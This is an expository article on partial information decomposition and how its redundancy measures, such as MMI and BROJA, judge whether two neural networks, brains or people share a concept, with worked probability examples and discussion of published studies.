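# Partial information decomposition and the measurement of shared representations

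## Sharing a concept as a question about three variables

Partial information decomposition is an information-theory method for splitting up the information that several variables carry about another variable. With two variables it yields four parts: what both carry, what only the first carries, what only the second carries, and what comes only from the two together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed the method to replace an older quantity that was sometimes negative. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) lists later applications to biological and artificial neural networks, gene regulation and labour markets. One use of the method is to examine the claim that two systems, such as two neural networks or a network and a person, share a concept.

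Claims of this sort are common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down how 162 vision models group 22,248 photographs of objects and found dimensions that recur across models. Human raters saw a common object or idea in 80% of the most widely recurring dimensions, and models with more of these dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, think it premature to conclude that all capable systems converge on one representation of the world. They expect partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations. Sharing is also a matter of degree among people. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, collected personal definitions of concepts from 125 participants and measured how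 far apart the definitions lay. They mention fairness, harm and truth as concepts for which the fit between human and model representations matters for safety.

Comparisons like these are between two systems. The recurrence score of Mahner and colleagues depends on how closely a dimension in one model matches its counterpart in the next. The score does not use concept labels, which raters added afterwards. But a claim that two systems share the concept "animal" involves three things: the two systems and which inputs show animals.

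### Two sources and a target

Let Y be the value of the concept on each input. If the concept is "animal" and the inputs are photographs, Y is 1 when the photograph shows an animal and 0 when it does not. Let X1 be what the first system does on each input and X2 be what the second does. Y is the *target*, and X1 and X2 are the *sources*. The question about sharing then becomes how much of the information about Y in X1 is also in X2.

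A source can be a whole layer of a network, a single feature inside it, a recorded brain response, or a behavioural response such as a rating or a key press, and the mathematics is the same in every case. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, for example, applies the method to neurons inside an artificial network. In brain imaging, *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* treats two recorded responses as sources and the stimulus as the target, to assess whether two regions represent the stimulus similarly.

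The researcher has to choose which variable is the target. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) had 14 people rate how much computer-generated faces resembled four colleagues, over 1,800 trials each. The target was the human rating, and the sources were two predictions of it, one from a network's activations and one from the three-dimensional shape of the face. The shared part was therefore information about human behaviour, common to the network and the face shape. Measuring what the person and the network share about face shape would require making face shape the target, and could give a different number. Williams and Beer stress that the parts change when the variables switch roles. In one of their small examples, two sources have a third of a bit of joint information about the target, by their measure. If one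 of those sources becomes the target instead, the other two variables have no joint information about it, because the original target already determines it.

Y, which consists of labels on inputs, also captures only a concept's extension, the things that fall under it. Psychologists distinguish this from the concept's intension, the properties that determine membership, as Durstewitz and Buehler explain. Two people who sort every photograph the same way for different reasons therefore have the same relation to Y.

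### The Shannon quantities

Four quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory, all measured in bits, give everything that the data can determine without further assumptions.

*Entropy*, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about Y. It equals the sum of −p log₂ p over Y's values, where p is the probability of each value. If half of the photographs show an animal, H(Y) is 1 bit. If one in ten does, H(Y) is 0.469 bits. No system can carry more than H(Y) bits about the concept on those inputs, so the choice of inputs limits every later measurement of that information.

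*Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose half of the photographs show an animal and a system labels 90% of each kind correctly. Before seeing the label, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows an animal. Afterward there is still a 10% chance that the label is wrong, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the label carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

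*Conditional mutual information*, I(X1;Y|X2), is what X1 adds for an observer who already knows X2. It can exceed what X1 carries alone. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ, a rule with the name exclusive-or, or XOR. X1 alone is worthless for guessing Y, so I(X1;Y) = 0. To an observer who knows X2, it gives Y away, so I(X1;Y|X2) = 1 bit. The information in the pair is the sum of what one source carries and what the other adds:

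I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2)

*Co-information* compares the two sources apart with the two sources together:

C = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y)

For XOR it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. If both sources are perfect copies of a fair bit Y, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 bit. Two rearrangements are useful later. C equals I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2), and it also equals I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y), the drop in the association between the two systems once an observer knows the concept's value. (Williams and Beer work with interaction information, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.)

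Neuroscientists long used the sign of this quantity to judge whether two neurons repeat each other or complement each other. Williams and Beer objected that it measures only the difference between the two effects. A value of zero may mean that neither effect is present, or that both are present and cancel out.

### Four atoms and three equations

To separate the two effects, Williams and Beer split I(X1,X2;Y) into four parts, or *atoms*. *Redundancy* is the information about the target that is available from either source alone. Each source may also have *unique information*, which the other lacks. *Synergy* is available only from both sources together. Liardi and colleagues compare redundancy to two letters with the same message, and synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter with the key, since neither is useful alone.

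The atoms have to add up to the Shannon quantities:

I(X1;Y) = redundancy + unique information of X1

I(X2;Y) = redundancy + unique information of X2

I(X1,X2;Y) = redundancy + both unique parts + synergy

The data determine the left-hand sides of the three equations. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so one remains free. Choosing a value for any one atom, usually redundancy, determines the other three by subtraction. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives redundancy − synergy = C, whatever value is chosen.

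The missing number matters because the three equations cannot distinguish between cases like the following two. In the first, Y consists of two independent fair bits, and each system contains one of them. In the second, both systems contain a fair bit A, and each also has a private random bit; Y consists of A and a second bit that indicates whether the private bits differ. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, give the same figures for both: 1 bit from each system, 2 bits from the pair, and a co-information of zero. Yet it is hard to see what the systems would have in common in the first example, while in the second they plainly share one bit and the other is plainly synergistic.

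A *redundancy measure* is a formula that fills the gap. Three conditions on such formulas go back to Williams and Beer, who derived them as properties of their own measure. Later authors treat them as axioms for any measure, and Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *On extractable shared information*, state them in this form:

- *Symmetry*: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- *Self-redundancy*: the redundancy of a single source is simply its mutual information with the target.
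- *Monotonicity*: adding a source never raises redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if one of the sources already present is a function of the new one.

For the third, *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) compares redundancy to the overlap of sets, which cannot grow as more sets are added.

For two sources, the axioms set an upper and a lower bound on redundancy. The redundancy of X1 alone is I(X1;Y), and adding X2 cannot raise it. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so redundancy is at most the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). The lower bound follows from introducing a third source that always has the same value. This source carries no information, so its redundancy alone is zero. It is also a (trivial) function of X1 and of X2, so adding them to it leaves the redundancy at zero. Removing the constant source from the three can only raise redundancy or leave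 it unchanged, so the redundancy of X1 and X2 is at least zero. The interval between the bounds is wide, and Rauh and colleagues describe the axioms' bounds as crude.

### The admissible range

The lower bound rises if synergy must also be nonnegative. The requirement that every atom be nonnegative is called *local positivity*, and it is an assumption beyond the three axioms. We write R for redundancy and consider each atom in turn.

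1. The unique information of X1 is I(X1;Y) − R. It is non-negative only if R ≤ I(X1;Y).
2. In the same way, the unique information of X2 requires R ≤ I(X2;Y).
3. Synergy is R − C, so R must be at least C.
4. Redundancy itself must be at least zero.

Together, these conditions mean that R is at least the co-information C, or zero if C is negative, and at most the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). This interval, called the *admissible range*, always contains at least one point, because C equals I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2) and conditional mutual information is never negative, so C cannot exceed I(X1;Y) or, by the same reasoning, I(X2;Y). Van Santen and colleagues, who credit Goodwell and Kumar with the observation, also prove the converse, that every value in the range leaves all four atoms non-negative.

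So for two sources, any measure that never produces a negative atom is a rule for picking a point in this range. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to defining the atoms. Some of them allow negative atoms and can give values outside the range. Redundancy or synergy is negative below the range, and the unique information of the weaker source is negative above it.

On the same data, raising redundancy by a tenth of a bit lowers each source's unique information by a tenth of a bit and raises synergy by the same amount. So if one measure gives a higher value than another for the information two systems share, it must also give a higher value for the information available only from their combination.

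Some conclusions hold at every point of the range. Positive co-information implies some redundancy, and negative co-information implies some synergy. If X1 carries more information about Y than X2 does, X1 has unique information at least as large as the difference. The weaker source is not guaranteed to have any unique information, because it has none at the top of the range.

The width of the range is the smallest of four numbers: I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y), and the information about Y that each system adds to the other. The range is a single point when one system carries no information about the concept or adds none to what the other carries. Otherwise, the choice of measure matters. Suppose Y is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, and each system sees one of the bits. Each then carries 0.311 bits about Y and the pair carries 0.811, so C is −0.189 and the range runs from 0 to 0.311.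 Van Santen and colleagues point out that these figures don't determine whether the 0.311 bits in one system are the same content as the 0.311 bits in the other, and that either end of the range is defensible.

### Four cases

From here on, four small distributions serve as test cases for what it means to share a concept. In the first two, Y is a fair bit, such as "animal" or "no animal", and each system gets it right 90% of the time. These two cases differ in where the mistakes occur.

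| Y | X1 | X2 | Probability, same errors | Probability, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

With *same errors*, X1 and X2 are identical, including their mistakes, so the pair carries 0.531 bits, the same as either one alone. Real systems sometimes come close to this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in a causal reasoning problem trips up people and language models in similar ways, and that even unusual failures on particular items recur across the 46 models in the study.

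With *independent errors*, each system has a separate 10% chance of a flip. The pair now carries 0.742 bits, because agreement is stronger evidence than either verdict alone. The systems agree on 82% of inputs, and an agreed verdict is right almost 99% of the time. On the other 18%, both answers are equally likely. A researcher has to run both systems on the same inputs to distinguish this case from the previous one, because the tables of X1 against Y and X2 against Y are the same in both cases.

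In the *different halves* case, the concept has two independent components and each system encodes a different one. For example, Y might record whether a statement is true and whether the speaker believes it, with one system encoding the first and the other the second.

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.25 |

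Each system carries 1 bit and the pair carries 2. This is also the first of the two look-alike examples above.

In *different inputs*, Y is again a single fair bit, but on any given input only one system carries information about Y. For example, one network might recognise animals only in photographs and the other only in drawings, with half of the inputs of each kind. The case comes from *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018), where it is called PwUnq, for "pointwise unique".

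| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| no answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | no answer | 1 | 0.25 |
| no answer | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each system determines Y half of the time and provides no information about it otherwise, so each carries 0.5 bits about Y. Together they always determine Y, so the pair carries 1 bit.

The Shannon quantities for the four cases, in bits, are these:

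| Case | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | I(X1;X2) | C | Admissible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 only |
| Independent errors | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 to 0.531 |
| Different halves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Different inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

In every row, the two systems have the same amount of information about the concept, but the equal scores don't show whether it is the same information. This problem also arises in real comparisons. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models and people anchor the meaning of abstract concepts, finds that models can use each kind of anchor at fairly human rates overall but attach them to different concepts than people do.

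The I(X1;X2) column shows why the association between two systems is a poor measure of what they share about a concept. The value is one bit in both the "same errors" and "different inputs" cases. In the "different inputs" case, that bit only identifies which system is answering and is unrelated to whether the input shows an animal.

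## Shared information as an equal amount

The simplest way to choose a value in the admissible range is to compare amounts of information and ignore their content. If one system carries 0.3 bits about a concept and another carries 0.5, on this view they share 0.3 bits, because both carry at least that much. Williams and Beer used a version of this idea in the paper that introduced the decomposition, and a simpler version later became one of the field's most popular measures.

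### The minimum for each value of the concept

Mutual information is an average over the values of the target. Williams and Beer pointed out that two sources can have the same average while informing an observer about different values. They therefore began with *specific information*, the information that a source gives about a single value y:

I(Y=y; X) = Σₓ p(x|y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y|x)]

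The first logarithm is the surprise of y before the observer sees X, and the second is the surprise afterwards. Specific information is thus the average drop in surprise on inputs where Y equals y, and its average over all values of Y is the mutual information. Their redundancy measure, I_min, takes the smaller specific information at each value and then averages:

I_min = Σ_y p(y) min{I(Y=y; X1), I(Y=y; X2)}

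One of their examples, restated here with animals, shows why they compare the systems value by value. Cats, dogs and birds each appear in a third of the photographs. The first system only distinguishes birds from the other animals, and the second only distinguishes dogs. Each carries 0.918 bits about which animal is present. When the animal is a bird, the first system identifies it, which provides 1.585 bits, while the second only rules out a dog, which provides 0.585. The figures are reversed for dogs. Both systems provide 0.585 bits for cats, because each rules out one alternative. The smaller figure is 0.585 for every animal, so I_min is 0.585 bits. Each system has another 0.333 bits of unique information, and the synergy is also 0.333 bits, since only the two together can identify a cat.

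### The minimum for the concept as a whole

The *minimum mutual information* measure, or MMI, skips the step of going value by value:

R = min{I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)}

The MMI redundancy is the largest value in the admissible range. It is never below I_min, because an average of minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. In the animal example, MMI gives 0.918 bits of redundancy and no unique information, even though only one system can recognise a bird.

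Van Santen and colleagues describe MMI's atoms as layers of a cake whose total height is the information in the pair. The bottom layer is the redundancy, which both sources provide. The middle layer is the stronger source's unique information. The top layer is the synergy, which only the pair provides. The synergy therefore equals whatever the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known.

The same construction works for any number of sources and never produces a negative atom. Five sources have 7,579 atoms, but MMI derives them all from 31 mutual informations, one for each group of sources. Van Santen and colleagues also prove that MMI gives every collection of sources at least as much redundancy as any other non-negative decomposition does. So if MMI is 0.05 bits, two systems share at most 0.05 bits about the concept under every measure that avoids negative atoms. A high MMI doesn't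 establish that they share much, because other measures may give a much lower redundancy.

In the four test cases, I_min and MMI agree (all values in bits):

| Case | Redundancy | Unique to each system | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0.211 |
| Different halves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different inputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both measures assign zero unique information to every system in every case. Redundancy is also the same whether two systems make the same mistakes or independent ones, and only the synergy differs.

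### The same amount but different content

The standard objection to this view is the different-halves case, in which one system represents whether a statement is true and the other represents whether the speaker believes it. Suppose the statement is false and the speaker believes it, so that Y is (0, 1). This value has probability 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. The first system's response leaves two equally likely possibilities, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's leaves (0, 1) and (1, 1), so either response reduces the surprise to 1 bit. Each system therefore gives 1 bit of specific information about this value, and the same is true for the other three values of Y. I_min is therefore 1 bit. MMI is also 1 bit, because each system carries 1 bit overall.

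Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argued that this answer contradicts a basic intuition about redundancy. The two independent sources give the same amount of information about Y, but the content differs because they change an observer's beliefs in different directions. Harder and colleagues proposed a further axiom, the *identity property*, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is simply the pair of them. Here that mutual information is zero. Their own measure compares the probability distributions over Y given each source's responses, and it satisfies the axiom. However, the axiom conflicts with other attractive requirements once there are three sources.

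I_min can also fall when the target becomes more detailed, an observation Liardi and colleagues credit to Bertschinger and colleagues. By this measure, two systems might share less about a finer concept than about a coarser one. MMI avoids this problem because adding detail to the target cannot lower either mutual information.

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* defends the answer of 1 bit. It treats information as the exclusion of possibilities. On the question of whether Y equals (0, 1), each system's response excludes half of the probability, all of it from values other than (0, 1). The two responses exclude different sets of values, but the exclusions are the same with respect to that question. The paper also warns against intuitions about how the target was made. Someone could build Y from the two sources, or from the first source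 and a bit that indicates whether the sources differ. The two distributions are the same apart from the names of Y's values, so a measure that depends only on the distribution must give the same result for both. If the four values had been named A, B, C and D, it would be less obvious that each system "has" a separate half.

The defence shows that 1 bit is a coherent answer, but it gives little support to a claim that two systems share a concept. If the target is the truth of the statement, MMI gives zero, because the second system carries no information about it. MMI also gives zero if the target is the speaker's belief, or whether that belief is correct. A researcher who reported 1 bit of shared information about the pair could not name any of these three variables as one that both systems carry information about.

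### Why MMI spread

The early measures applied to discrete variables, whereas brain recordings and network activations are usually continuous. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, studied variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, in which all relationships are linear. He proved that for a one-dimensional target, every non-negative decomposition whose redundancy depends only on how each source separately relates to the target is the same as MMI. The result covers I_min, the measure of Harder and colleagues, and BROJA, which Bertschinger and colleagues and Griffith and Koch proposed independently. Researchers with roughly Gaussian data could therefore use MMI's one-line formula without first deciding which of these measures was correct.

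This is because a substitute distribution always exists. Suppose the target has a correlation of 0.6 with the first system and 0.4 with the second, so that the second carries 0.126 bits about it. Another Gaussian distribution has the same two correlations, but its second system is a noisier version of the first. In that distribution, the second system adds no information about the target beyond what the first carries, and the admissible range shrinks to a single point, 0.126 bits. A measure that does not depend on how the two systems relate to each other has the same value for both distributions, so that value must be 0.126 bits.

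Barrett concluded that this kind of redundancy does not depend on the correlation between the sources. He also noted that it adds no knowledge of the system beyond the separate mutual informations, and he found the synergy more useful.

Barrett showed that the coincidence breaks down for targets with more than one dimension, because the substitute distribution does not exist in general. A concept represented as a vector of several features is such a target, and a yes-or-no label such as "animal" is not Gaussian. Even with Gaussian data and a one-dimensional target, measures that take account of the relation between the sources can give lower values than MMI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) therefore calls MMI canonical for Gaussian variables and recommends treating it as an upper bound elsewhere.

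### What two separate scores can establish

A different argument for MMI needs no Gaussian assumption. Van Santen and colleagues prove that MMI is the only non-negative measure whose redundancy depends on I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y) alone. Their proof also uses a substitute. Keep the stronger system, and replace the weaker one with a copy of the stronger that is blank on a random fraction of inputs. Choosing the right fraction gives the copy exactly as much information about Y as the weaker system had. Everything in the copy is also in the stronger system, so all of its information must be redundant. A measure that sees only the two amounts has to give the same answer for the original pair. (The theorem requires the measure to be non-negative on distributions with the extra "blank" value too.)

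When the two systems encode different halves, both amounts are 1 bit, so the copy has no blanks and the substitute is a pair of systems that both encode the speaker's belief. The two scores are therefore the same whether the systems encode the same half or different halves.

This limits a researcher who has only a separate score for each system, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads the concept from its activations. Any non-negative redundancy figure that depends only on how much information each system carries is MMI, whether or not the researcher chose it. A better measure requires knowing something about which inputs each system gets right or how the two systems' responses vary together.

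Goodwell and Kumar used the second kind of knowledge to repair MMI. Their rescaled redundancy, I_RR, starts at the bottom of the admissible range and moves up in proportion to the association between the sources:

I_RR = max(0, C) + λ × (width of the range), where λ = I(X1;X2) / min{H(X1), H(X2)}

For different halves, λ is zero, and so is the redundancy. For independent errors, I_RR is 0.387 bits, within the range of 0.320 to 0.531. The different-inputs case shows a weakness of I_RR, which counts any association between the systems, even one unrelated to the concept. As a result, λ is 2/3 in that case and the redundancy is 0.333 bits.

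### MMI in studies of brains and networks

In *Disentangling redundant and synergistic interactions*, Ferreyra, Plegat and colleagues (2025) used MMI to compare human listeners with two artificial networks. They recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 21 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG) while the people listened to two-second natural sounds. The networks had almost the same architecture and the same training data, but one produced probabilities for sound categories and the other produced a position in a continuous space of word meanings. For each network layer and each moment of the brain response, the researchers built a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how much the response differed between each pair of sounds.

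The sources in the decomposition were two brain matrices from different times, and the target was the matrix from a network's third layer. Redundancy therefore measured the information that the two brain matrices shared about the network's arrangement of the sounds. Measuring what the brain and the network shared about the sounds would instead require the brain and the network as sources and some property of the sounds as the target.

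The word-meaning network had more redundancy and more synergy, each as a fraction of the total information, on sounds for which the two networks' third layers agreed least. Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the brain integrates semantic features over time. Under MMI, however, redundancy before division by the total is the smaller of two brain–network mutual informations, so a network that matches the brain better at both moments has more of it. MMI is easier to defend here than in many studies because Barrett's coincidence applies, as far as the estimation method's assumption of a Gaussian relationship after rescaling each variable holds. The target also meets the coincidence's requirement, since it has one number per pair of sounds.

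The coincidence helps less with a study of language models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which Riedl and Rosas summarise. The sources were either attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, or expert modules, which a model uses selectively. The researchers recorded the size of each unit's output at every token. They used a time-lagged decomposition with MMI to measure how the activity of each pair of units predicted the pair's later activity, and ranked the units by synergy relative to redundancy. Middle layers were more synergistic, while early and late layers were more redundant. This pattern appeared in several model families but not in untrained networks. Disabling synergistic heads disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks. Reinforcement learning gave larger gains when it targeted synergistic regions, but supervised fine-tuning did not.

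These interventions are good evidence that the ranking picks out important heads. It is less certain that the heads' information is synergistic. Barrett's theorem does not apply here because the target, a pair's later activity, is two-dimensional. If two unrelated heads each predict only their own next output, they form a different-halves case spread over time, and MMI assigns them positive synergy. Van Santen and colleagues cite a related result by Varley that MMI's synergy can increase when a system is split into disconnected parts.

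Van Santen and colleagues also measured how much of MMI's synergy depends on the convention of choosing the top of the range. They simulated three families of distributions and calculated the share of the synergy that another non-negative measure could set to zero:

| Simulated family | Share of MMI's synergy due to the convention |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no target, sources contribute additively to its log-odds | 68% |
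| The same, with an added interaction between the sources | 44% |
| Gaussian variables | 22% |

In the additive family, MMI gave synergy above 1% of the total information in 86% of the distributions, although the sources did not interact on the log-odds scale. In 46% of them, all of that synergy came from the convention. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the width of the admissible range with any MMI result, so that readers can see how much lower the synergy could be.

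The convention also removes the weaker source's unique information. To keep a decomposition manageable, researchers sometimes merge all variables but one into a single source, which usually carries more information than the remaining variable. Van Santen and colleagues point to a 2026 preprint on networks of psychological symptoms that used such a merged source and found unique information at or near zero for every pair. MMI guarantees that result whenever the merged source carries at least as much information as the remaining variable. Comparing one neural network with a large pool of others would usually give that network zero unique information too, even if it recognised animals that every network in the pool missed.

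## Shared information as equal usefulness for decisions

Under MMI, the two systems in the different-halves case share one bit, although the first is useful for finding out whether the statement is true and the second for finding out whether the speaker believes it. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) turned this kind of comparison into a definition. A system has unique information about the target if, for at least one decision, an agent who sees its responses can expect to do better than an agent who sees the other system's. If there is no such decision, all the system's information about the target is shared.

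### Decisions and garbling

A decision problem consists of the probabilities of the target's values, a set of actions, and a reward for each combination of an action and a value. An agent sees a system's response, works out how likely each target value is given that response, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell makes it unnecessary to check every possible decision one by one. It states that X2 is at least as good as X1 for every decision about Y exactly when X1 is a *garbling* of X2, meaning that some random transformation of X2's responses, applied without using Y, reproduces X1's statistical relation to Y. If such a transformation exists, an agent with access to X2 can apply it and then act as an agent with X1 would. The other direction, that X1 is better for some decision if no such transformation exists, is harder to prove.

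Suppose one system labels 90% of animals and 90% of other photographs correctly, and a second system manages 74% of each. Take the first system's labels and flip a random 20% of them. An animal now gets the label "animal" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the rest of the table follows in the same way:

| Photograph | First system: "animal" | First system: "no animal" | After flips: "animal" | After flips: "no animal" |
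|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| No animal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The flipped labels have the same statistical relation to the concept as the second system's labels, so the second system has no unique information. This is true even if the second system correctly labels some photographs that the first gets wrong, because a garbling only has to match the probabilities, not the individual answers.

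In other pairs, each system is more useful for some decisions. Suppose one system labels every animal correctly but also labels half of the other photographs "animal". The other system never makes that mistake but misses half of the animals. If half of the photographs show animals, each system carries 0.311 bits. Now suppose an agent loses 10 points for each missed animal and 1 for each false alarm. With the first system, it can limit its average loss to 0.25 points per photograph. With the second, it can do no better than answering "animal" every time, which loses 0.5 points on average. If the two penalties are swapped, the second system is better. Neither system is a garbling of the other, so both have unique information, whereas under MMI neither has any.

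Whether one system is a garbling of another does not depend on how common animals are, as long as both kinds of photograph occur. Comparing how many bits the systems carry about the target is also not enough to tell whether one is a garbling of the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that one system can carry at least as much information as another, however often each value of the target occurs, and still be worse for some decision.

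### The BROJA measure

Blackwell's theorem establishes whether unique information is zero, but not how large it is when it isn't. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) repeats the warning for every measure built on the same idea. To obtain a number, Bertschinger and colleagues also assumed that unique information should depend only on the joint probabilities of X1 and Y and the joint probabilities of X2 and Y. They reasoned that these probabilities already determine which decisions favour which system.

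The resulting measure, BROJA, is an optimisation over imaginary joint distributions of X1, X2 and Y. The two tables stay fixed. The relation between the two systems, for each value of Y, can vary in any way that the tables allow. The redundancy is the highest co-information that any of these distributions has:

R = max C_Q, over all joint distributions Q with the same two tables as the data

The independent-errors case gives a concrete example. The tables fix each system's accuracy at 90% for both kinds of photograph. They leave open how often both systems are wrong about the same photograph, which could be anywhere from never to 10% of the time. These are three of the possibilities, with the overlap of errors the same for both kinds of photograph:

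| Both systems wrong | Information in the pair (bits) | Co-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.800 | 0.262 |
| 1% of photographs (the actual case) | 0.742 | 0.320 |
| 10% of photographs (same errors) | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Co-information is highest in the last row, where the two systems make all their mistakes together. The BROJA redundancy is therefore 0.531 bits, which is all the information either system carries. The synergy is the information the real pair carries minus the lowest value in the table, or 0.742 − 0.531 = 0.211 bits.

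BROJA takes an extreme value because of a bound on the unique information. I(X1;Y|X2), the information X1 adds to X2, is the sum of X1's unique information and the synergy. By assumption, the unique information is the same in every distribution in the set, while the synergy may differ. If synergy is never negative, the unique information cannot exceed the smallest value of I(X1;Y|X2) in the set. BROJA sets it equal to that value, which also gives the highest co-information. Any other non-negative measure that depends only on the two tables gives no more unique information than BROJA, and so at least as much redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues consider their choice natural because synergy concerns how the three variables behave together, and under BROJA the presence of synergy can never be inferred from the two tables alone. The optimisation is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck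 at a local optimum that is not global.

When the two systems encode different halves of Y, Y determines both systems' responses, so only the original distribution matches the tables. Its co-information is zero, so BROJA gives 0 bits of redundancy and one bit of unique information to each system. More generally, BROJA satisfies the identity property.

| Case | Redundancy | Unique to each system | Synergy |
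|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0.211 |
| Different halves | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different inputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the different-halves row differs from the MMI results. In the other three cases, the two systems have the same relation to the target, so each is a garbling of the other.

### Are independent errors shared information?

BROJA distinguishes two systems that make the same mistakes from two that make independent ones only in the synergy. This does not depend on its optimisation, because every non-negative measure that depends only on the two tables gives a redundancy of 0.531 bits in both cases. When the errors are the same, 0.531 bits is the only admissible value. When they are independent, the tables are the same, so the redundancy must be too.

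The argument for this result is that either system could replace the other. A wildlife agency that plans to buy one of two image classifiers, and cares only about whether a photograph shows an animal, has no reason to prefer either. This holds however the agency weighs misses against false alarms, and even if the two classifiers never err on the same photograph. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) gives BROJA's unique information a second interpretation, from cryptography. In this setting, one party observes X1, another observes Y, and an eavesdropper observes X2. The unique information of X1 is an upper bound on the rate at which the two parties can create a secret key if only one of them sends messages.

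James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2017), in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, object that BROJA can be seen to "artificially correlate the sources" and so overestimate redundancy, because it counts identical but independent channels as fully redundant. In the example, the optimisation replaces two systems that err together on 1% of photographs with two that err together on 10%, and calculates redundancy from the replacement. *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement* (2018) presents both sides. The optimisation does correlate the sources, but if redundancy depends only on the two tables, this does no harm, because redundancy is the same before and after. However, the pair carries less information about the target after the change, so the optimisation may have removed some of the structure it was supposed to measure. The disagreement is about whether redundancy depends only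 on the two tables, and a better algorithm would not resolve it.

Critics can also argue that the decisions in the definition are too narrow, because each involves one agent who sees one system. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 20, and the agent may decline to answer. With one system that is right 90% of the time, answering loses 1.1 points on average, so the agent declines and earns nothing. An agent who sees both systems can answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent, the agent earns an average of 0.81 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.61 points per photograph. If they make the same errors, the second system does not help.

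A defender of BROJA can accept this example and reply that the benefit comes from combining the systems, so it counts as synergy. The two sides then disagree about how to classify the same 0.211 bits. At the lowest admissible redundancy, 0.320 bits, each system has 0.211 bits of unique information and there is no synergy. Van Santen and colleagues note as a drawback that this choice treats information as unique to one system even though the other system's responses could simulate it.

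For claims about shared concepts, BROJA is suited to judging whether one system could replace another, such as whether a model could take over a human rater's job. It is poorly suited to judging whether the model and the rater find the same photographs difficult, which error consistency measures. It also does not show that one network could use another's activations directly, which model stitching tests.

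The different-inputs case, with one network for photographs and one for drawings, shows how much the redundancy depends on the target. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, although the two networks never provide information about the same image. If the target also records whether the image is a photograph or a drawing, each network carries 1.5 bits about it and the pair carries 2. BROJA then gives 1 bit of redundancy, because both networks reveal the type of image, and each network has 0.5 bits of unique information about animals. The result changes even though the networks are the same, because an agent's reward can now depend on the type of image, which makes one network more useful than the other for some decisions.

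### Degrees of garbling

Blackwell's criterion does not distinguish a system that is almost a garbling of another from one that is far from it. *Deficiency*, a concept from the statistician Lucien Le Cam, measures this distance. It is the gap that remains after randomly transforming one system's responses to imitate the other system as closely as possible.

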